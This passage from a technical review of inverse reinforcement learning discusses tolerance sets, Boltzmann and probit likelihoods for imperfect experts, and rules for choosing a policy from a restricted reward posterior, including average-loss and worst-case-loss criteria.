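The second test is more impressive because no demonstrator was close to optimal. But a constant reward would score a perfect 0 on this measure, so the results depend on the rule for picking a reward as well as on the joint set. Every demonstrator had the same declared limit of 0.1, whether they knew one portal or twenty, so the experiment provides little evidence about the value of knowing each demonstrator's error level.

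The other experiment used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small language model, to score answers to arithmetic questions. Each question required one to five calls to tools such as "add" and "divide". Each of five demonstrators knew one tool and wrote a placeholder for the others. Kim and colleagues trained the model on these faulty answers, using penalties instead of strict constraints. They measured how often it scored a correct answer higher than an answer with a single wrong tool name.

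This happened 64% of the time with one demonstrator and 75% with all five. The maximum-entropy method averaged 32%, worse than the 50% that Kim and colleagues assign to a constant reward. They did not use the learned scores to train a model to answer questions, so the experiment tests how well the method ranks answers but not how well an agent would act on those scores.

### When a declared limit is wrong

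Intersecting the sets gives the most weight to the strictest limits, whereas a likelihood adds up evidence from everyone. Kim and colleagues construct a case where this difference favours intersection. One demonstrator takes the better of two actions 99% of the time and has a declared limit of 0.01. Many others always take the worse action and have a limit of 1, which no loss can exceed. The good demonstrator's limit keeps the mismatch below 0.03. With enough bad demonstrators, however, the maximum-entropy method prefers the worse action, because its model assumes that everyone chooses the better action more often than not.

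The same feature makes intersection fragile. Suppose the true pair in the three-state example is (1, 0.2), and the observer believes that an expert who goes to C loses at most 0.5. The real loss is 0.8, so the observer excludes the true reward, and further data cannot restore it. The set never becomes empty, because a constant reward satisfies every limit. The only sign of the error might be that the set's prior probability becomes suspiciously small.

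When the limits are unknown, Kim and colleagues suggest starting with generous limits and lowering them while watching performance on validation data. This is reasonable for tuning an algorithm, but the resulting set loses the recovery guarantees, because the theorems assume that the limits don't exclude the true reward. Comparisons between demonstrators may be easier to obtain than limits. Knowing that one demonstrator outperforms another by at least some positive margin adds a linear inequality that also excludes constant rewards.

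### Giving mistakes a probability

The other repair is a soft likelihood. In the Boltzmann model, which Ramachandran and Amir used, the expert takes action a in state s with probability

exp(βQ*(s, a)) / Σ exp(βQ*(s, a′))

where the sum runs over all the actions and Q* is the action value if the agent acts optimally afterwards. The inverse temperature β sets how reliably the expert picks the best action. At β = 0, the expert chooses at random.

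Under the pair (0.5, 0.6), going to C is best and going to B is a slight mistake. The optimal action values are 0.3 for staying, 0.5 for B and 0.6 for C, which give these probabilities:

| β | Stay | Go to B | Go to C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.280 | 0.342 | 0.378 |
| 10 | 0.035 | 0.259 | 0.705 |
| 50 | 0.000 | 0.007 | 0.993 |
| Hard rule | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Qiao and Beling's Gaussian process model uses a probit likelihood, which adds normally distributed noise to the action values and computes the probability that the chosen action's value is still higher than an alternative's. With a noise standard deviation of 0.1, an expert prefers B to C with probability 0.24 if B is worse by 0.1, and 0.0002 if it is worse by 0.5. For the same gaps, the Boltzmann model with β = 10 gives 0.27 and 0.007 when B and C are the only options. The two models give small mistakes similar probabilities, but the probit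 model gives large ones a much lower probability.

As β increases without limit, the Boltzmann probability of a uniquely best action tends to 1 and that of any worse action to 0. Actions tied for best share the probability equally. The posterior therefore tends to the truncated prior if the region has positive prior probability and ties have prior probability zero. With the uniform prior on the box, after one trip to B, about 9% of the posterior is outside the wedge at β = 10 and about 2% at β = 50.

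With nine trips to B and one to C, the posterior exists for every finite β. As β grows, it concentrates around the line b = c and in the limit becomes uniform along it, matching the limit of the tolerance sets. At a fixed β, the counts provide information that the hard rule ignores. Odds of nine to one imply that β(b − c) is about 2.2, so B is better than C by about 0.22 if β is 10, and by 0.04 if β is 50. The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the rewards, so doubling every reward and halving β leaves them unchanged. An observer therefore needs outside information to tell a careless expert with strong preferences from a careful one with weak preferences.

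Mandyam, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Kernel Density Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, object that a likelihood built from Q values may not produce rational updates. This concern is justified if the observer uses exp(βQ*) without dividing by its sum over actions. At β = 10, the undivided likelihood would favour (0.5, 0.6) over (0.2, −1) by a factor of 20 after a trip to B, although B is the best choice only under the second pair. With the division, the probability of the trip is 0.26 under the first pair and 0.73 under the second, so the likelihood favours the second.

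Their own example is less convincing. In it, a reward has a higher posterior probability after whichever of two observations it makes less likely. Bayes' rule allows this, since an observation that is unlikely under one reward still supports that reward if it is even less likely under the others. They suggest estimating the likelihood from recordings of agents with known rewards instead, but many observers don't have such recordings.

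### When the average contradicts the expert

Choi and Kim's objection to the average reward applies to soft likelihoods. They illustrate it with a chain of five states. One action moves the agent right with probability 0.6 and left with probability 0.4, and the other always returns it to the first state. The discount factor is 0.9. The true rewards are 0.1 in the first state, 1 in the last and 0 in between, so the optimal policy always takes the first action. The observer sees this action in every state and has to infer only the rewards of the two end states, r₁ and r₅, each between 0 and 1.

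With normal priors centred on the true values, the average reward makes returning the better choice in the first state. With a uniform prior, it also does so in the second state. The most probable reward gives the correct policy under both priors. The expert in this example made no mistakes, so the average reward's error comes entirely from allowing for them.

The region's shape explains the result. If an agent that tries to move past either end stays where it is, the expert's policy is optimal only when r₁ is at most about 0.26 times r₅. These rewards form a thin triangle that covers 13% of the square of possible rewards, so even a modest likelihood for rewards in the other 87% can move the average outside the triangle. A uniform prior truncated to the triangle has an average of about (0.09, 0.67), which must lie inside because the triangle is convex.

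Choi and Kim also compared the average with the most probable reward on larger grids, using the same soft likelihood for both. The observer had ten recordings of 50 steps each. The table gives the value lost by following the optimal policy for each estimate.

| Grid and unknown weights | Average, normal prior | Most probable, normal prior | Average, uniform prior | Most probable, uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
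| 24 × 24, 36 weights | 2.21 | 0.16 | 1.38 | 0.13 |
| 24 × 24, 144 weights | 0.54 | 0.45 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| 32 × 32, 64 weights | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.35 | 1.63 |
| 32 × 32, 256 weights | 0.90 | 0.77 | 2.24 | 1.34 |

They conclude that the most probable reward was consistently better than the average, but this is true only with the normal prior, which they also used to generate the true weights. With the uniform prior, the most probable reward lost more value than the average in one of the four cases and was further from the true weights in all four. They computed the average with a slow Markov chain, so sampling error may account for part of the average's disadvantage.

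In a simulated car race, the most probable reward led to a clearly better policy than the average reward. The expert liked high speed but cared mostly about reaching the goal, which took about 20 steps. The policy from the most probable reward took 25 steps, and the policy from the average took 33. The average gave too much weight to speed relative to the goal, so the car spent longer driving fast on the track.

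### Estimating how careless the expert is

The observer rarely knows β. In *Hierarchical Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim (2015) put a prior on β and estimate it together with the reward. They also learn the mean and variance of the reward prior from the data. Since the choices depend on β and the rewards only through their product, the estimate of β still depends on what the priors imply about the size of the rewards.

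The experiments tested the method on two kinds of imperfect expert, neither of which follows the Boltzmann model. Experts of the first kind choose at random among actions whose values are within ε of the best. The earlier method, with β fixed at 1, did best when the expert's error level matched that value, and worse when the expert was more or less careful. Estimating β gave the smallest loss at every error level. When ε was large, all the methods found policies better than the expert's own.

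The second kind of expert plans only a few steps ahead, and no method improved on it. This expert makes the same mistake every time the payoff is too far away. The Boltzmann model assumes that mistakes are independent, so an observer using it interprets a repeated mistake as a preference. A larger β or more recordings would make the observer more confident of the wrong answer.

### Conflicting choices without mistakes

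Another possibility is that someone else made the single trip to C. *Nonparametric Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Data-Parallel Gibbs Sampling* (Katupilla and Lakshminath, 2026) assumes that recordings come from an unknown number of experts with different rewards. Its sampler alternates between assigning recordings to groups and estimating a reward for each group. On a grid of 100 cells, it perfectly separated 20 recordings by two experts with opposite tastes. With three experts, it found the right number, but its grouping scored only 0.48 to 0.58 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, because two of the experts behaved too similarly.

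They use a Boltzmann likelihood within each group, but grouping would also make the hard constraint workable. If one person made the nine trips and another made the tenth, the first person's rewards satisfy b ≥ 0 and b ≥ c, and the second person's satisfy c ≥ 0 and c ≥ b. Each region is a full wedge. But enough groups can explain any set of choices, so the prior has to penalize additional groups.

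Recent work on large environments also uses soft likelihoods. In *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues (2026) train a neural network to output a joint normal distribution over optimal action values, from which they derive a distribution over rewards. The joint distribution includes how the action values vary together, which matters because adding a constant to all the values in a state doesn't change the Boltzmann probabilities. They train the network on screen images from games, which have too many states for anyone to list an inequality for each. A normal distribution could not represent the sharp edge of a truncated prior, even if the expert were perfect.

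### Making the tolerance uncertain

The tolerance set is the safer repair when the environment is small and there is a trustworthy bound on the expert's loss. It assumes nothing about how mistakes arise, so it covers both short-sighted and clumsy experts as long as the bound is true. The Boltzmann model is better suited to an expert who mostly chooses well and slips at random, because it uses how often the expert takes each action, and later observations can outweigh a misleading one. The Boltzmann model takes more computation, though, and its posterior may have several peaks.

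An observer who has only a rough idea of the bound ε can combine the two by giving ε an exponential distribution with mean 1/β. The probability that ε is at least as large as the expert's loss L under a given reward is then exp(−βL), so averaging over ε multiplies that reward's prior density by exp(−βL). In their paper on the five-state chain, Choi and Kim show that, with this weight and a uniform prior, the most probable reward is the one that Ng and Russell's method for recorded trajectories returns.

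Every reward in the optimality region has zero loss and keeps its full weight, so the prior odds between these rewards don't change, as under the hard rule. Outside the region, the weight decreases smoothly. For an expert who goes to B, the pair (0.5, 0.6) has a weight of 0.37 at β = 10 and 0.007 at β = 50. The loss is a convex function of the reward, so if the prior is normal or uniform on the box, the posterior has no separate peaks and hit-and-run can sample from it. The posterior's average reward can still fall outside the region.

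This also reduces the effect of a wrong limit. In the earlier case, the observer thought the expert who went to C lost at most 0.5, when the real loss was 0.8. If 0.5 is instead the mean of an exponential distribution, the true reward keeps a weight of exp(−1.6), or about 0.2, and later evidence can still raise its probability.

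## Choosing a policy from the restricted posterior

Suppose someone closes the road to B in the three-state example, so an agent at A can only stay or go to C. With r(A) fixed at 0, staying returns 0 and going to C returns c, so the right choice depends on whether c is positive. The expert's move to B showed only that c is no larger than b. The observer has to choose between staying and going to C based on a distribution over c.

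### Planning with the average reward

The loss of a policy π under a reward r is the value of the best permitted policy minus the value of π. Its average over the posterior is

E[loss of π] = E[max V^π′(r)] − E[V^π(r)]

where the maximum is over all permitted policies π′. The first term is the same for every π, so it doesn't affect the choice. In the second term, the value of a fixed policy is linear in the reward. Averaging that value over many rewards therefore gives the value under the average reward r̄:

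E[V^π(r)] = V^π(r̄)

So the optimal policy for r̄ has the smallest expected loss. Ramachandran and Amir proved this for their posterior. Lazzati and Metelli repeat the proof for a new environment in which the agent must also keep an expected cost below a limit. The limit rules out some policies, but the value of each remaining policy is still linear in the reward.

With a uniform prior on the box from −1 to 1, the posterior mean of c is −2/9, so the agent should stay at A, even though c is positive with posterior probability 1/3.

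The proof assumes that any uncertainty about the new environment is independent of the reward. If the observer infers the rewards and transition probabilities together from the expert's choices, the two are usually correlated, so the observer has to average each policy's value over joint samples.

It also assumes that the agent learns nothing more about the reward before acting. If the agent could ask the expert about c first, it would go to C only when c is positive and would get 1/9 on average, compared with 0 for staying. Asking is therefore worthwhile if it reduces the agent's reward by less than 1/9, but the observer can't work this out from the average reward alone.

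### When nothing has changed

In the original environment, the agent can copy the expert, so the observer gains nothing from the posterior. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* points out that a reward with the same optimal policies as the true one is enough to compute an optimal policy. Under the hard likelihood, the average reward is also enough if the expert was optimal.

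Lazzati and Metelli prove a similar result for an expert who follows the Boltzmann model and visits every state. Under their prior for this case, the average reward differs from the true reward only by scaling and potential shaping, so an agent that plans with it avoids the expert's mistakes. But an observer who knows the expert's exact choice probabilities could do the same by picking the expert's most frequent action in each state. The posterior is therefore useful only when the environment or the permitted actions change.

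### Using any reward in the region

The rule that requires the least computation is to pick one reward that makes the expert's policy optimal and plan with it. This takes one linear or quadratic program and one planning problem, and the observer doesn't have to weigh the rewards in the region against each other. Lazzati and Metelli call this a "best-case" method because it works well if the chosen reward is the true one.

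The expert's policy is optimal under every reward in the region, but, as Lazzati and colleagues note, how well other policies perform depends on the reward. Once B is closed, only those other policies are available. The table shows what three ways of picking a reward imply for an agent at A.

| How the observer picks the reward | (b, c) | Best choice with B closed |
|---|---|---|
| Closest to a prior mean of (0, 1), with a margin of 0.2 | (0.6, 0.4) | go to C |
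| Largest margin, with a penalty on non-zero rewards | (1, 0) | either |
| Largest gap over an agent that acts at random | (1, −1) | stay |

All three pairs make going to B strictly best in the original environment, so the expert's behaviour can't distinguish them.

The last row uses the rule from Kim and colleagues' portal experiment, with a random policy as the baseline. They suggest this baseline when there is no natural one. The rule excludes constant rewards, which give every policy the same return. In the example, the random policy has value 0.4(b + c) at A, so the gap is 0.6b − 0.4c, which is largest at (1, −1). But if the observer bounds the rewards with a simplex instead of the box, the same rule gives B a reward of 1 and the others 0, and the agent is indifferent between A and C.

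### Minimising the worst-case loss

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, see no good reason to expect an arbitrary reward from the region to give a good policy, and they object that methods which pick one don't estimate how much the agent might lose. They recommend the choice with the smallest worst-case loss over the region. This needs no prior weights and bounds the loss for every reward in the region. If the bound is too large, the observer can collect more evidence or accept a weaker guarantee.

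In the three-state example, staying loses the most when b = c = 1, and going to C loses the most when c = −1. Both worst-case losses are 1, so the rule ranks these two policies equally. An agent can do better by randomising. If it goes to C with probability 1/3 at each step, its value is c/2, and it never loses more than 1/2.

| Policy with B closed | Worst-case loss | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
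| Stay at A | 1 | 1/9 |
| Go to C | 1 | 1/3 |
| Go to C with probability 1/3 at each step | 1/2 | 2/9 |

The randomised policy halves the worst-case loss but doubles the average loss compared with staying. This is reasonable for an observer who has no confidence in the prior and must avoid a large loss. The rule doesn't require a prior, but the policy it selects depends entirely on the bounds the observer chooses for the region. If c could be as low as −2, the rule would make the agent less likely to go to C, even if the observer thought such values almost impossible.

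The computation is also harder. The worst-case loss of a candidate policy with occupancy measure d is the largest value of r·(d′ − d)/(1 − γ) over every reward r in the region and every achievable occupancy d′. If d′ is fixed, finding the worst r is a linear program. But finding the worst-case loss of a single candidate can require solving one such program for every deterministic policy.

Solving for r directly means maximising a convex function, because the value of the best policy is convex in the reward. Such a function can have many peaks at the corners of the region, and a local search may stop at one that isn't the highest. Lazzati and Metelli call the problem "generally computationally hard" for this reason. An observer can instead replace the region with a few thousand sampled rewards, compute the best value under each and choose a policy with one linear program. This can underestimate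 the worst case, because the samples may miss the most damaging rewards.

Some narrower questions are easy to answer, such as how much better one given policy is than another. Rob-ReL, the algorithm in Lazzati and Metelli's robustness paper, estimates this difference. It solves two convex problems to find the smallest and largest differences that the region allows, then returns their midpoint. The largest possible error is half the gap between them.

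One experiment tested this on a simulated road with three lanes and three kinds of object, each of which a person called Alice valued differently. Always steering right was truly worth 0.39 more to her than always steering left. Six demonstrations and comparisons were consistent with a difference anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. The algorithm returned 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82, whereas an arbitrary reward from the region could have been wrong by 1.64. However, the range includes zero, so the feedback had not established which policy Alice preferred.

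### Minimising the average loss

The average rule uses the whole posterior, and once the observer has the average reward, there is only one planning problem to solve. The rule accounts for both how likely a loss is and how large it could be. With the uniform prior on the box, it recommends staying at A, because the losses from going to C are larger and more likely.

The disadvantage is that the answer depends on prior weights that the expert's behaviour can't correct. Suppose r(A) is also uniform between −1 and 1. The expert's choice of B implies that B has the highest of three independent rewards. Nothing distinguishes A from C, so each has an average reward of −1/4, and the agent is indifferent between staying and going. The worst-case rule still gives the two choices equal losses.

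The recommendation changed because fixing r(A) at 0 placed A's reward in the middle of the range. C had lost a comparison with B, so its reward was probably below the middle. When r(A) is also unknown, the observer treats the expert's move as evidence against A as well as C.

The correlation between b and c matters even more. In the table, the rewards are jointly normal, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the expert has already gone to B.

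| Correlation of b and c | Average of c | Probability that c > 0 | Choice with B closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | −0.65 | 0.20 | stay |
| 0 | −0.38 | 0.33 | stay |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | either |
| 0.9 | 0.47 | 0.75 | go to C |

If A is home and B and C are restaurants, a high correlation between their rewards is sensible. Someone who leaves home for one restaurant probably wants to eat out and would go to the other if the first were closed. If C is a swamp instead, the move to B gives the observer no reason to think the person would go to C. The observed move is the same in both cases, so the difference has to come from the prior.

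### The average in closed form

Under the equal-volume prior, the observer can calculate the average reward without sampling. Suppose first that the observer knows the expert's action in every state. The possible rewards then form a box in the value and advantage coordinates. Each state value V(s) is uniform on an interval centered at 0, so its average is 0. The advantage of each action the expert didn't choose is uniform between −C₂ and 0, so its average is −C₂/2. The reward is linear in these coordinates, so its average is 0 for the expert's actions and −C₂/2 for all others.

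Now suppose the expert never visits some of the states. There is one box for each way of completing the policy, and all the boxes correspond to equal volumes of rewards, so they get equal weight. The averages in the visited states don't change. In an unvisited state with A actions, each action is the best one in 1/A of the completions and has an average of −C₂/2 in the rest. Its overall average is

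−(C₂/2)(1 − 1/A)

Adding C₂/2 to every reward and then dividing by C₂/2 doesn't change which policies are best. The resulting reward is 1 for the expert's action in a visited state, 0 for the other actions there, and 1/A for every action in an unvisited state. The transition probabilities, the discount factor and both limits no longer appear in the reward.

Lazzati and Metelli derive a similar formula for a Boltzmann expert who visits every state. The average reward for an action, after rescaling, is the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of the expert's most frequent action in that state. Suppose such an expert at A goes to B 70% of the time, goes to C 25% and stays 5%. The rewards for these actions are 0, −1.03 and −2.64. If B is closed, the agent goes to C because the expert chose it more often than staying, a preference that a perfect expert's behavior would not have shown.

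For the perfect expert in the three-state example, the hard version assigns a reward of 1 to going to B and 0 to staying at A or going to C. The expert never visits C, so if the agent has three equivalent actions there, each has a reward of 1/3. With B closed, staying returns 0 and going to C returns 0.5 × 2/3 = 1/3. Going to C is therefore better under the closed-form average, whereas staying was better under the uniform prior on b and c.

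This version gives each action its own reward, which explains much of the disagreement. Under the equal-volume prior, staying for one step and going to C have the same average advantage. Under the uniform prior on state rewards, the averages are −0.28 for staying and −0.78 for going to C. Going to C is worse because it is permanent, while staying for one step only delays the move to B. Once B is closed, staying means taking an action the expert rejected again at every step, while going to C means taking a rejected action only once. An observer who believes the expert cares about places should prefer the prior on state rewards here.

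### Inferring aims or imitating actions

Lazzati and Metelli ran simulations on a 10-by-10 grid, where the agent could move in four directions or stop. In the original grid, the expert moved right for a few steps and then stopped. In the new grid, each movement action took the agent in the opposite direction, and in some runs certain cells were off limits. They planned with the closed-form average and compared the result with a mimic, the policy whose occupancy measure in the new grid was closest to the expert's in the original.

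The two policies were quite similar, since both favoured repeating the expert's actions in the cells the expert had visited. The mimic gave more weight to cells where the expert had spent more discounted time, while the average reward weighted all visited cells equally. Simulations with randomising experts gave similar results. The comparison was with a mimic, not a known true reward, so it illustrates how the method behaves but doesn't show whether the expert would have approved of the result.

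The method is equivalent to imitation when the expert's policy is deterministic and covers every state, and there are no new constraints. Planning with the closed-form average then returns the expert's old policy in every new environment, so the agent would drive onto a bridge on the expert's route even if it had collapsed. The new transition probabilities make no difference because the expert's actions have a reward of 1 in every state and no action has a higher reward.

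Other priors can have the same effect. The expert's behaviour restricts the advantages but not the state values V. If the average of V is the same in every state, the expert's actions have the highest average reward, and an agent that knows the expert's whole policy will copy it. To learn about the expert's aims, the observer needs a prior that connects V to the advantages.

Restricting rewards to states makes such a connection. Suppose someone swaps the two roads out of A, so that the action that used to lead to B now leads to C, and vice versa. With the uniform prior on b and c, the average rewards are 5/9 at B and −2/9 at C, so the agent switches from the expert's old action to the other one and reaches B. With the closed-form average, repeating the old action gives 1 immediately and 1/3 for each step at C, for a total of 1.33. The other action gives 0 immediately and 1 for each step at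 B, for a total of 1, so the agent repeats the old action and ends up at C.

A more patient agent, with a discount factor of 0.95 in the new environment, would go to B instead, because the total is 7.3 for the old action and 19 for the other. This method therefore mixes a preference for the expert's actions with a preference for the places the expert visited, and the balance depends on the discount factor. If the observer also knew that the expert would have stayed at C, each step there would also have a reward of 1, and the agent would repeat the old action at any discount factor.

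Repeating the action is sometimes right. A driver who gives way to pedestrians may value giving way in itself, while a driver who turns left usually wants to get somewhere. Lazzati and Metelli designed the method for observers who have no information of this kind, and it gives them a predictable default that takes little computation. They acknowledge that earlier researchers had considered the corresponding reward for a soft model, found that it could cause errors in new environments, and added assumptions to get a reward that transfers better. The closed-form average is closer to imitation than to inference about aims, and an observer who knows whether the expert cares about actions or outcomes should include that knowledge in the prior.

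### Checks before using the result

1. **Check that the expert's policy is optimal in the original environment under the chosen reward.** With the hard likelihood and a complete policy, the average reward can fail this test only if there is a mistake in the inequalities or the sampler. Otherwise, it can fail even if the computation is correct. A reward chosen by the worst-case rule can also fail, because, as Lazzati and Metelli point out, it may lie outside the region.
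2. **Check that the decision survives a change of prior and bounds.** In the three-state example, raising the upper limit on b and c from 1 to 2 changes the average of c from −2/9 to 1/12, so the agent goes to C instead of staying. The observer should then say that the expert's behaviour doesn't settle the choice.
3. **Report how much the posterior samples disagree in the new setting.** The observer finds the best policy for each sampled reward and compares it with the chosen one. With the original uniform prior, staying is best with probability 2/3, loses 1/9 on average and loses 1 in the worst case.
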